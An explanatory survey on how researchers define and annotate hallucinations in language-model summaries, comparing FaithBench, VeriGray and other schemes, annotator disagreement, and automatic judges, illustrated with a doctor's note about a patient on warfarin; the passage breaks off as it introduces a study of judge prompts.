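"Last August" is a good case for the first label because, in October, it could mean the August two months ago or the one in the previous year. The obesity example is odder because the sentence, though broadly true, doesn't summarise anything about lunch, and it is hard to imagine a reader welcoming it. The definition given to the annotators therefore required an addition to be acceptable, but the example apparently required it only to be true.

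The *FaithBench* team chose passages whose summaries five automatic detectors had disagreed about, because they thought people's time was better spent on hard cases than obvious ones. After a pilot, they removed passages that contradicted themselves or required knowledge of European sport, which many annotators lacked. The final collection has 750 summaries, one by each of ten models for each of 75 passages. Eleven people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled the summaries, and two or three of them read each one.

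The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements, but they didn't have to change their labels. Before the discussion, agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Afterwards, agreement depended on which labels counted as separate classes.

| Classes compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent (no hallucination) and Unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, Benign and Unwanted | 0.679 |
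| Consistent or Benign, Questionable, and Unwanted | 0.582 |

*FaithBench* argues that the lower figures justify the extra labels because they show how subjective borderline cases are. They do show that, but a label is only informative if different people give it to the same additions. The figures suggest that annotators often didn't, especially with Questionable. To use that label, each annotator also has to predict whether other people would disagree, which a researcher could find out more directly by counting their votes.

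### How the definition changed a ranking

Researchers can use these labels to count hallucinations strictly or leniently. The table shows the share of each model's 75 summaries that counted as hallucinated under three definitions, with the model's rank in brackets, where 1 means the fewest hallucinated summaries. Each summary's label is the most severe one that any annotator gave to any part of it.

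| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or Questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% (1) | 53% (1) | 67% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2) | 53% (1) | 61% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (3) | 55% (3) | 68% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% (3) | 61% (4) | 83% (7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% (5) | 67% (6) | 77% (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% (6) | 64% (5) | 69% (4) |
| Phi-3 mini | 65% (7) | 75% (7) | 80% (6) |
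| Command R | 68% (8) | 84% (10) | 92% (10) |
| Mistral 7B | 69% (9) | 77% (8) | 84% (8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% (10) | 79% (9) | 85% (9) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place if only unwanted hallucinations count, but falls to seventh if benign ones count as well. In 16 of its 75 summaries, the worst thing the annotators found was a benign addition, compared with four for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Someone choosing between the two would therefore have preferred Claude if they didn't mind true background, but not if they wanted nothing beyond the source. Under the strictest definition, GPT-3.5 Turbo beats the newer GPT-4o.

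These results are useful for understanding definitions, but not for choosing a model. All ten models are long out of date, and Vectara has since rebuilt the ranking that supplied the passages, with a harder test for newer systems. The passages were also unusually difficult, and some models differ by only two or three summaries.

Researchers tend to merge or drop the middle labels when they need a simple score. To test detectors, the *FaithBench* team counted Benign as faithful and Questionable as hallucinated. Tamber and colleagues, who include many of the same people, later gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported. This produced 84 benign and 67 questionable summaries. They considered all 151, a fifth of the collection, too ambiguous and left them out of their main comparison of detectors.

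Tamber and colleagues also describe Benign more simply, as information that world knowledge supports but the article lacks. This version leaves out whether a reader would accept the information. The label is therefore easier to apply and close to Cao and Wang's "world knowledge" category, but it no longer describes what a reader wants.

### Asking for outside evidence

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, consider the definitions of Benign and Questionable too vague to apply consistently. Their own scheme, VeriGray, replaces the question of what a reader would accept with a question about evidence. Annotators label each sentence of a summary by working through a decision tree, which comes down to these questions:

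1. Does the sentence state a fact? If it only says something like "Would you like to learn more?", the label is *No-Fact*.
2. Does the document entail it? If so, it is *Explicitly-Supported* or *Implicitly-Supported*.
3. Does the document contradict it? If so, it is *Contradicting*.
4. If neither, does the document entail it when combined with outside knowledge? If so, it is *Out-Dependent*. If not, it is *Fabricated*.

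When the sentence or the document has several possible meanings, the annotators answer the questions for each meaning. If the answers lead to different labels, the sentence is *Ambiguous*.

The definitions use the entailment signs from the two rules for faithfulness and factuality. Here *D* is the document, *E* is outside knowledge about the world, and *s* is the sentence.

| Label | Definition | In the rewrites for Mrs Lind's daughter |
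|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in *s* | The paraphrase |
| Implicitly-Supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but *s* is not Explicitly-Supported | Still taking warfarin three months after the diagnosis |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ ¬*s* | The right leg |
| Out-Dependent | *D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s* | The rat-poison fact |
| Fabricated | *D* ⊭ *s*, *D* ⊭ ¬*s* and *D* ∪ *E* ⊭ *s* | The leg pain |
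| Ambiguous | Different labels for different meanings | None |

Ding and colleagues assume that *D* and *E* never contradict each other. This keeps the logic simple, but it excludes documents with factual mistakes, such as the doctor's note in which a typist wrote "left" for "right".

Their main example is about golf. According to the document, Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person yet to wear a green jacket in 1963, and he had six by 1986. The summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. This follows only if the reader knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, which the passage shown doesn't explain, so *D* ⊭ *s*. Wikipedia's page on Augusta National, the club that hosts the tournament, supplies that fact, so *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s* and the summary sentence is Out-Dependent.

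With only two labels, a golf fan would probably call the sentence faithful, and someone who has never watched golf might call it a hallucination. Under VeriGray, they should agree, because the label depends on whether the document explains green jackets, not on whether the annotator knows about them. An annotator who chooses Out-Dependent must also cite a reliable web page, so anyone can check the decision.

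### How often sentences needed outside evidence

Ding and colleagues built their test set from the passages and summaries in *FaithBench*, but did not reuse its labels. They removed passages that contradicted themselves or were less than twice as long as their summaries, and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 8B. The resulting set has 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences.

Two graduate students who specialise in language processing labelled the sentences and checked each other's work. Five language models then judged the sentences that weren't labelled Ambiguous or Out-Dependent. If any model's judgement differed from the label, the students looked at the sentence again.

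Of all the sentences, 61% were Explicitly-Supported and 13% Implicitly-Supported. About 15% were unfaithful, most of them Fabricated (12% of the total), and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous. Another 9% were Out-Dependent, meaning that they went beyond the passage but outside sources confirmed them, although the prompt had told the models to rely only on the passage.

The models differed greatly:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fewest unfaithful sentences (3%).
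- GPT-5 had 6% unfaithful sentences, but another 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous.
- Qwen3 8B had 32% unfaithful sentences.

GPT-5's figures give a rough idea of how often a newer model's additions are true. Few sentences in the set were Ambiguous, so most of GPT-5's 16% were probably Out-Dependent. If so, outside evidence confirmed considerably more of its unsupported sentences than it left unconfirmed. In the 2020 study of BBC summaries, false additions outnumbered true ones by about eight to one. The contrast is large, though the two results aren't directly comparable because Ding and colleagues labelled single sentences and used difficult passages.

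Claude's result also shows how much the measured rate depends on the scheme. Annotators for *FaithBench* found an unwanted hallucination in 48% of Claude's summaries, whereas Ding and colleagues labelled only 3% of its sentences unfaithful. Part of the gap arises because one unfaithful sentence is enough to make a whole summary count as unfaithful. But the summaries in VeriGray average about five sentences, so a 3% sentence rate could affect at most about 15% of them. Other differences must account for the rest. Some of Vectara's original passages were written to trick models, for instance by combining facts about two unrelated people, and the filter for short passages probably removed many of these. The *FaithBench* ranking also used the harshest label from any annotator, while the VeriGray annotators settled on a single label.

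### What Ding and colleagues found wrong with the older labels

Ding and colleagues list four sentences from *FaithBench* that they consider mislabelled. Because the examples were selected, they can't show how common such mistakes are, but they show different ways a middle category can go wrong.

The clearest example is again about golf. Players scored five holes-in-one in a day, equalling a record from 2002, and Camilo Villegas scored two of them. One summary says that Villegas tied the record with his two. This is a plain misreading, and Ding and colleagues label it Fabricated, but two of the four *FaithBench* annotators had called it Questionable and one had called it Benign. When a scheme has a label for debatable cases, annotators can use it for errors they haven't fully worked out.

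In the second example, an article mentions the Booker Prize's 46th year, and the summary gives the year as 2014. All the annotators had labelled this consistent. Ding and colleagues label it Out-Dependent, because the reader needs to know which year was the 46th. Under the *FaithBench* definitions, it should have been labelled Benign. The annotators overlooked a true addition, perhaps because it looked ordinary.

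The other two corrections are less convincing. An article says that a factory "was hit by another explosion" in July 2013, and the summary calls this the last one. Ding and colleagues choose Out-Dependent because a reader needs outside knowledge to tell whether the explosion was the most recent. But their definition applies only if outside knowledge confirms the sentence. If there had been a later explosion that the summary should have counted, the sentence would be false and the label wrong.

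The last example is about a Russian jet that Turkey shot down. According to the article, Turkey insists that the jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which the summary changes to "Syrian airspace". The *FaithBench* annotators all labelled this Unwanted. Ding and colleagues label it Ambiguous, because "its" could refer to different countries. The original label seems better, because "its" most obviously refers to Turkey, and it would make little sense for Turkey to order a jet out of Syria's airspace. Even with VeriGray's more formal definitions, someone still has to decide which meanings are reasonable.

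### Testing the definitions on difficult additions

The definition of warfarin is Benign under *FaithBench*, since it is true and the daughter welcomes it. Its label under VeriGray is less clear. Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of language, including the meanings of words, as part of every document's background rather than as outside knowledge. If "a drug that makes it harder for blood to clot" is what "warfarin" means, the note already supports the definition, and the label should be Implicitly-Supported. If it is a fact about medicine, the label should be Out-Dependent. The formal definitions don't settle which it is, and dictionaries and encyclopedias would both include it.

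The rat-poison fact tests whether the labels can handle a true but irrelevant addition. Ding and colleagues' scheme clearly labels it Out-Dependent, because anyone can find a source for it. But useful background, such as the reason for Mrs Lind's blood tests, gets the same label. So would any true public statement that the note doesn't support, even "Paris is the capital of France", because *E* can entail it without *D*. The green-jacket sentence, by contrast, needs both. Giving these two situations separate labels would be easy, but it still wouldn't identify which facts the reader needs.

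*FaithBench* has the opposite problem with the rat poison. Its definition of Benign does mention the reader, and the daughter wouldn't welcome the fact, so the fact isn't Benign. It should be Unwanted, but it fits neither kind of Unwanted content. It isn't intrinsic, because the note doesn't contradict it, and it isn't extrinsic, because that label is only for content that isn't factual. An annotator who followed the obesity example instead of the definition would call it Benign.

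A more serious test is a true addition that misleads. Suppose the rewrite says, "Mrs Lind started taking warfarin in March. Many people who have had a clot in the leg need it for only three months." Both sentences are true, but doctors keep some patients on the drug for longer. Mrs Lind has now been taking it for more than three months, so her daughter might conclude that the doctors had forgotten to stop it.

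Under VeriGray, the second sentence is Out-Dependent because medical sources support it. Labelling one sentence at a time misses the false impression, which comes from reading the two together. Under *FaithBench*, the label depends on who "a reader" is. The daughter would judge the sentence Benign, since she would find it helpful and doesn't know why it is misleading, but a doctor would want it removed. Whether readers find an addition acceptable is therefore a poor guide to whether it is harmful when they know less than the writer.

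The table compares the labels from all four studies, assuming that annotators follow the written definitions.

| Addition | Cao and Wang | Ferracane and colleagues | *FaithBench* | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of warfarin | World knowledge | World-knowledge error | Benign | Out-Dependent or Implicitly-Supported |
| Rat-poison fact | World knowledge | World-knowledge error | Unwanted, or Benign by the obesity example | Out-Dependent |
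| "Only three months" | World knowledge | World-knowledge error | Benign to the daughter, Unwanted to a doctor | Out-Dependent |
| Leg pain | Extrinsic error | Circumstantial inference | Unwanted, or Benign if it seems like common sense | Fabricated |

A requirement for evidence helps most with the leg pain. An annotator could defend it as common sense under *FaithBench*, whose guidelines accept some inferences as benign. In one example, a passage says that a university has students from 90 countries and that 23% of its students belong to minorities, and the summary calls the student body diverse. An annotator using VeriGray would instead look for a page confirming that Mrs Lind's leg hurt, find none, and choose Fabricated.

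The same requirement penalises true private facts. Under VeriGray, "Led a team of five" in the daughter's CV would be labelled Fabricated even if she had led one. Neither scheme has a label meaning "ask the author".

### Separate labels for source and truth

A middle category puts the labels on a single scale from faithful to hallucinated. But whether the source supports added content is a separate question from whether that content is true, and some newer schemes label the two separately.

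*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) takes this approach to answers about geography that models write from a supplied brief. Evaluators split each answer into claims and check whether each claim comes from the brief and whether it is correct.

| | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|
| From the brief | Brief-true | Brief-false |
| From outside the brief | Recall | Hallucination |

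The definition of warfarin and the rat-poison fact would count as *recall*, which covers correct or reasonably defensible outside knowledge. The leg pain would count as a hallucination, which here includes anything nobody can verify. The scheme also has a rule for conflicts, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues recommended. If the brief contradicts outside facts, the brief takes precedence.

This has a practical advantage over a single middle category. The share of claims that come from the brief shows how closely a model keeps to its source, the errors among those claims show how accurately it represents that source, and the split between recall and hallucination shows how reliable its additions are. In *FaithBench*, the label for unwanted hallucinations covers both misreadings and inventions, and readers can distinguish them only if the annotator also recorded the kind.

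Evaluators check claims from the brief only against the brief, so a copied mistake still counts as correct. If a doctor's note names the wrong leg and the rewrite repeats it, evaluators would label the claim brief-true. Catching that error requires judging every statement independently against the source and against the world. The question-answering dataset in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels faithfulness and factuality separately, so it can represent statements that are faithful but false or unfaithful but true.

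Neither of these schemes records whether the reader wants the addition. SALSA's annotators judge relevance, though, and Vendeville and colleagues tie it to a particular audience. Annotators could label relevance as well as source and truth, provided the guidelines specify whether the reader is Mrs Lind's daughter or her pharmacist.

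## Why do annotators disagree about the same addition?

Suppose a rewrite says that doctors started Mrs Lind on warfarin because of the clot, and three of five annotators call "because" an addition. The other two may accept inferences more readily, know what warfarin is for, or have skimmed the sentence. The vote would be the same in each case, but a clearer rule about inference would help only if the annotators disagree about which inferences to accept.

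In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to separate wrong labels from debatable ones. They took 1,749 examples from 14 collections used to test fact-checking software, including RAGTruth. Each example paired a document with a statement labelled as supported or unsupported. Four language models judged every example, and three further model-based checks removed poorly argued verdicts. Two of the researchers then examined each of the 344 examples in which a remaining verdict contradicted the original label.

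The reviewers decided that the original label was wrong in 117 cases and the models were wrong in 68. The other 159 were ambiguous, meaning the reviewers disagreed or saw something debatable. Wrong and ambiguous labels together made up about 16% of the examples. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original collections, because they had filtered out about 42% of the statements, mostly for being unclear by themselves, and had balanced the labels.

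They sorted the ambiguous examples by main cause.

| Cause | Share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | The document gives part of a person's name and the statement gives all of it |
| Language | 29.6% | A key phrase has more than one meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

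Many of these are the kind of small addition that models make when rewriting. For example, replacing "Mr Juncker" with "Jean-Claude Juncker" would fall under context. One example can also have several causes, so the shares are only a rough guide.

### What annotators know

In one example that Seo and colleagues found, the document and the statement used different names for a football club, "United" and "Red Devils". An annotator who knows that both can mean Manchester United would probably call the statement supported, while one who doesn't might call it an addition. The green jackets in the golf summary caused the same difficulty.

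Annotators can also miss an addition when they already know the information it contains. An annotator who knows what warfarin does may not notice that the doctor's note never explains it.

In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how much text annotators with different backgrounds deleted. They had 40 people correct a language model's answers to questions in Chinese, 15 answers each. Participants who had studied computing deleted about 3,250 tokens (short units of text) on average, and the others deleted about 4,070. The researchers had expected the computing group to find more errors. They suggest that the others, most of whom had a background in the humanities, knew more about the history and art in the questions. They didn't test this explanation, and deleting more text doesn't necessarily mean correcting the answers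 better.

### Sentences with more than one meaning

Two annotators with the same knowledge can still read a sentence differently. Ding and colleagues give the example of a summary in which a plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". According to the article, protests in 2007 led to the move, but the article doesn't date the move itself. The summary is faithful if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but contains an unsupported date if it refers to the relocation.

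The largest body of evidence on such cases comes from fact-checking. *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) used claims based on yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Crowdworkers judged whether Wikipedia passages supported each claim, refuted it or did neither ("neutral"). Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, was only 0.488. The table shows how annotators voted on some examples.

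| Claim | What the passage contains | Supported | Neutral | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK | The coins match British ones in size, weight and metal, and some circulate in Britain | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| You cannot have a skunk as a pet | Keeping a skunk is legal in Britain | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth | Most adults have four, but some have more | 3 | 2 | 0 |
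| Red-eared sliders can live in the ocean | These turtles spend the winter at the bottom of ponds or shallow lakes | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The votes on the coins depend on whether annotators read "can" as "is possible" or "is legal". The claim about skunks doesn't specify a country. The other two claims depend on inference. Having six wisdom teeth is probably rare if most people have four, and a list of ponds and lakes suggests that the turtles don't live in the sea, but neither conclusion has to be true.

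To find out how much such features matter, a linguist on the team classified most of a sample of 384 examples. Vague words, missing details and inferences that were only probable had the strongest links with disagreement. All the measured features together, including negation and text length, accounted for about 37% of the variation in agreement.

Annotators who reached different verdicts also tended to rely on different sentences. On passages where verdicts varied, agreement about which sentences counted as evidence (alpha) was 0.264 among all annotators and 0.565 among those who gave the same verdict. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from which sentences annotators looked at, as well as from how they interpreted them.

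These rates don't apply directly to rewriting because the claims came from search queries. A summary is written from its source, so it should match that source more closely.

### How much inference to allow, and what guidelines omit

SHROOM, a series of competitions in detecting hallucinations, provides evidence from tasks closer to rewriting. For the first competition, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, collected 4,000 model outputs: 1,500 translations, 1,500 dictionary-style definitions and 1,000 paraphrases. Five crowdworkers judged each output, answering yes or no to whether a reference text supported everything in it.

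The annotators were split on 29% to 32% of the items, depending on the part of the dataset. One split was over the word "cigarette", which some people take to mean tobacco unless told otherwise, while others think it covers anything rolled up and smoked. The annotators rarely all agreed that a paraphrase was a hallucination. The organisers left out summarisation because they considered its annotation too unreliable, so the splits come from tasks they thought were easier to label.

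Most disagreements in the fact-checking data were about whether the passage contained enough information. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis of the same annotations, reports that annotators were divided between "supported" and "neutral" in 20,366 cases and between "refuted" and "neutral" in 10,778, but between "supported" and "refuted" in only 6,248. The instructions had told them not to use world knowledge, but such a ban evidently doesn't settle how far a reader may go beyond the literal words.

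Ding and colleagues blame much of the disagreement about faithfulness on guidelines that don't specify how much common sense annotators may use. In their view, the "generic hearer" in the AIS scheme doesn't specify this either.

Some gaps in the guidelines are easy to close. A guideline could, for instance, allow annotators to accept rounding to the nearest whole number or completing a well-known person's name. It could also specify the intended reader, which ElabEval's guidelines didn't do. But a rule that makes annotators consistent can still be a bad one, for example if it makes them all reject the addition "because of the clot".

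### Mistakes by annotators

Annotators also make plain mistakes, such as missing that "left leg" has become "right leg". While collecting the fact-checking data, the researchers reviewed over 12,000 annotation tasks and found that about 3.2% broke the guidelines, not counting differences of opinion. They had checked error-prone annotators more often, so the rate for the whole dataset may be lower.

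Mickus and colleagues also checked for careless annotation. They reviewed 200 annotations, half of them by the five fastest annotators, who had each finished 20 items in under three and a half minutes. They judged all 200 to be sound, but they passed any annotation for which they could reconstruct some reasoning. This is a lenient test of a yes-or-no answer, because a lucky guess would pass and a misreading might too.

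The 117 wrong labels that Seo and colleagues found suggest that annotators overlook support as well as errors. After the researchers corrected these labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the number of "unsupported" statements fell by about a fifth and the number of "supported" ones rose slightly, so more corrections must have gone from "unsupported" to "supported" than the other way. One likely reason is that annotators have to find the relevant sentence in a long document before accepting a statement, and they can miss it, as some of the people checking the Cochrane summaries did. But the researchers could find only mistakes that a language model had flagged, and models may detect one kind better than the other.

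### One label for several sentences

Annotators who label a whole summary also have to combine their judgements of its parts, and they can disagree about how to do this. Suppose two annotators agree that a rewrite has two faithful sentences and one unfaithful one. One may label the whole rewrite unfaithful because of the single unfaithful sentence, while the other may label it faithful because most of its sentences are.

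| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| In March doctors found a blood clot in Mrs Lind's left leg. | 1 |
| They started her on warfarin after she had complained of leg pain for weeks. | 0 |
| She has a blood test every two weeks. | 1 |

Under the usual strict rule, a summary is faithful only if every sentence is. Its score is therefore the lowest of the sentence scores:

min(1, 0, 1) = 0

An annotator who goes by the general impression may behave more as if taking the average:

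mean(1, 0, 1) = (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67

Two-thirds of the rewrite is faithful, so this annotator might accept it despite the invented leg pain.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether the labels in four benchmarks better match the minimum or the mean of sentence-level judgements. The benchmarks had only one label per summary, so the researchers had five open language models judge every sentence. They then correlated the summary labels with the minimum and the mean of each model's judgements for each summary.

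The mean correlated with the labels more strongly than the minimum did in 16 of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, although with perfect judges and strict annotators the labels would match the minimum exactly. The researchers counted the summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. One researcher then checked the sentences that all five had flagged in a sample of these summaries.

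| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean matched better | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Checked sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The correlations rely entirely on the language models' sentence judgements. If a model wrongly flags one sentence in a good three-sentence summary, the minimum drops from 1 to 0, but the mean drops only to 0.67. Such errors could make the mean correlate better than the minimum even if every annotator had followed the strict rule.

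Zhang and colleagues calculated how many errors their test could tolerate, then labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand. The judges' error rates were at most 29%, which was within the calculated limit in every case. But the calculation assumes that a judge's errors are independent and equally likely on faithful and unfaithful sentences, and real errors probably cluster in difficult passages.

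The two benchmarks with the clearest results also have the weakest labels for this purpose. In AggreFact-Other, the sentence splitter produced so many fragments that only 28 of the 61 sampled units were usable. In HaluEval, the "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries that came with the news articles, so errors in them show that the references are imperfect, not that annotators averaged their impressions.

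In the remaining two benchmarks, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the mean matched better than the minimum for only three of the five judges. This doesn't show that the annotators were strict, because in a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the correlation with the mean was only 0.03 higher than with the minimum even when 60% of the labels followed a lenient rule. The confirmed errors are more direct evidence that some "faithful" labels break the strict rule, although these two benchmarks had only 15 such errors.

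The same pattern appeared within sentences. Zhang and colleagues took two datasets in which people had labelled each summary sentence, and used a model to split each sentence into about five claims. The mean matched the human labels better for all five judges on both datasets. But when the researchers checked ten flagged sentences from each dataset, they confirmed an unsupported claim in only four from one dataset and five from the other.

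In one confirmed case, a voice vote in which "the ayes have it" became unanimous support. In another, the word "rare" was added to the description of an inherited disorder, though the source had no information about how common it was. The disorder is rare, so the annotator may have seen the word and accepted it as background. A "faithful" label doesn't show whether an annotator missed an addition, tolerated it or thought it too minor to matter. Researchers could find out by showing annotators the flagged sentence and asking whether they would change their label.

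Annotators could not average across sentences if they labelled each one separately and a program applied the strict rule. They would still need to read the whole text, because two true sentences can be misleading when read together.

### Discussion, evidence and expertise

The simplest remedy is to have annotators discuss their disagreements, which raised agreement in *FaithBench*. Discussion can quickly correct an oversight, since one annotator only has to point to the sentence the other missed. But agreement after a discussion may also mean that the more confident person won, so researchers should also report the level of agreement before the discussion.

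Discussion and review also leave some disagreements unresolved. Seo and colleagues assigned two reviewers to each difficult example. The reviewers spent about four minutes on each, but at first agreed in only 52.4% of cases. The team then checked 171 cases with differing answers for mistakes, and still classed 159 of the 344 examples as ambiguous.

Another remedy is to require evidence. Ding and colleagues asked annotators to give evidence and reasoning whenever they called a sentence unfaithful, and to supply web pages for outside knowledge. Annotators first had to pass a quiz on difficult cases. The annotation software highlighted relevant parts of the document and rejected labels that conflicted with the annotator's answers to intermediate questions.

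These measures should help most when annotators differ in knowledge or when one overlooks support for the addition. They help less with ambiguous sentences, because both annotators can quote the same words to support different readings. When annotators check each other's work, as these did, the second may also accept a label they would not have chosen themselves.

Experts may be better than crowdworkers at identifying ambiguity. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists decided whether summary sentences were ambiguous in a way that would affect their evaluation, and two experts made the final decision. Cohen's kappa for the resulting yes-or-no labels was about 0.73. No crowdworkers labelled the same sentences, so it isn't clear how much of this agreement came from expertise rather than the final review. The type of expertise matters too, since a linguist can spot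 that "in 2007" could modify two different parts of a sentence, but a doctor or pharmacist is more likely to notice a wrong explanation of warfarin.

### Rewriting instead of marking

Annotators who mark spans often disagree about where an error starts and ends. Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 edition of SHROOM, asked annotators to mark hallucinations in answers to questions. Liu and colleagues found a label that covered only the first two of the three characters in the Chinese word for "producer". In a nonsensical passage, annotators marked some percentage signs and brackets but not others.

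Liu and colleagues instead asked people to correct the 150 Chinese answers in the Mu-SHROOM test set directly, while a word processor recorded the changes. Four people corrected each answer, two with help from Google and two with help from GPT-4o. Anything they deleted counted as a hallucination. Whether they used Google or GPT-4o made no significant difference.

| Measure | Marking spans | Rewriting |
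|---|---|---|
| Average agreement on each token | 0.462 | 0.756 |
| Tokens per answer flagged at the 50% threshold | 195 | 269 |
| Tokens per answer flagged at the 75% threshold | 87 | 226 |
| Tokens per answer flagged by everyone | 30 | 157 |

Rewriting plausibly makes people more careful, because they have to produce a correct answer and can see whether it makes sense. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the people who marked spans were different annotators and had used Wikipedia instead of Google or GPT-4o. Up to six of them marked each answer, and six people are less likely than four to be unanimous. The agreement figure is the share of annotator pairs who treated a token the same way, without a correction for chance.

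Deleted statements also aren't always false. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant changed the film to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. The deleted sentence was true, but it no longer belonged in the answer once the film had changed.

In a rewrite of the note about Mrs Lind, an annotator might likewise delete the leg pain because it is invented and the rat-poison fact because it is useless, and the record of changes would not distinguish the two reasons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the need to separate hallucinations from correct but unnecessary detail. Annotators could mark each deleted detail as unsupported, false or unwanted. Researchers would also have to test the method on summaries and simplified texts, since this experiment covered only answers to questions.

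### Which disagreements are worth keeping?

Thorne and colleagues combined the votes on each Wikipedia passage into one label, using a program that estimates how reliable each annotator is. Three years later, Glockner and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, kept all of those votes instead. If three of five annotators choose "supported" and two choose "neutral", the passage gets a *soft label* of 60% supported and 40% neutral.

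They mainly argue that a single label discards legitimate interpretations. Annotators could mark their own verdicts as uncertain, or mark a neutral passage as relevant to the claim. On passages where at least one annotator had done either, single labels would have matched only 66.9% of the votes. Agreement was also much lower on these passages than on others with at least five votes (an alpha of 0.206 instead of 0.553), so annotators often knew that a case was debatable.

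The SHROOM competitions use both the majority vote and the disagreement among annotators. In 2024, the organisers ranked systems by how often they matched the majority vote, and broke ties by how well their confidence followed the share of annotators who had voted for hallucination. In Mu-SHROOM, which covered 14 languages, systems had to predict the spans that more than half of the annotators had marked, as well as those that only one or a few had marked, according to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025).

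However, a split vote among five people can come from individual mistakes rather than ambiguity. Suppose every item has a clear answer and each annotator independently gets one in ten wrong. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so about 41% of items would have at least one dissenting vote, and about 8% would have two or more. Mickus and colleagues concede that a larger group of annotators might have produced fewer split verdicts.

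*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) distinguishes disagreement that comes from the text from disagreement that comes from annotators' behaviour or vague guidelines. The second kind needs scrutiny before anyone treats it as meaningful. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) found that individual annotators can recognise an ambiguous sentence, and that ambiguity explains much of the variation in labels. To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, researchers could therefore ask each annotator whether a sentence has another reasonable meaning, instead of trying to infer this from the votes.

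In the rewrites about Mrs Lind, a split vote on "right leg" is an error to correct, because the note clearly has "left". A split on "because of the clot" should be resolved by deciding how to treat inferences and adding that decision to the guidelines. If annotators disagree about whether the definition of warfarin is helpful, their votes are worth keeping, along with a description of the reader each had in mind, because real readers differ in the same way. Votes on whether Mrs Lind really had leg pain are worth little, since two out of five annotators finding it believable doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that it happened.

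These choices can change which system ranks highest. Seo and colleagues compared nine models before and after correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples. MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, fell from second place to fifth. On the ambiguous examples alone, it came first, and the small Llama 3.1 8B beat OpenAI's much stronger o1. They suspect that the original collections labelled ambiguous cases by different conventions, so a model may score well on them by happening to match those conventions. They still recommend developing tests for ambiguous statements, because people and language models produce them all the time.

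## Can automatic judges tell elaboration from error?

A person may need several minutes to check one difficult summary, and a ranking of language models can involve thousands of summaries per model, so researchers use software for most of the checking. Some programs only test whether the source supports the text. Others can also use outside knowledge, and their judgments depend heavily on how the prompt defines a hallucination.

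### How the judges decide

An *entailment model* takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. Developers train it on pairs of texts labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. To check a rewrite, a researcher enters the source as the first text and the rewrite, or a single claim from it, as the second. If the probability is below a threshold, often 0.5, the rewrite counts as a hallucination.

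An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that takes the source, the rewrite and written instructions as input and outputs a label. The instructions serve the same purpose as an annotator's guidelines.

Consider two claims from the rewrites for Mrs Lind's daughter: that warfarin makes it harder for blood to clot, and that Mrs Lind had complained of leg pain for weeks. If S is the doctor's note and *c* is either claim, then

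The checker needs information about warfarin, from its own weights or from retrieved documents, to accept only the definition. Medical knowledge can't establish whether Mrs Lind's leg hurt, so a judge can at best label that claim unsupported.

In practice, few checkers rely only on the source. Entailment models are usually built on a pretrained language model, whose weights store facts, and an LLM judge still has its stored knowledge even when instructed not to use it. Either may accept a familiar fact because it is true, even though the source doesn't contain it.

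### Seven judges and two definitions

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the definition in the prompt matters. They had three small open models each answer 300 questions from three standard collections. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers by the factuality rule, which allows true additions, and found hallucinations in 401 of them.

Seven LLM judges then compared the same answers with the short reference answers that came with the questions. They did this with two main prompts:

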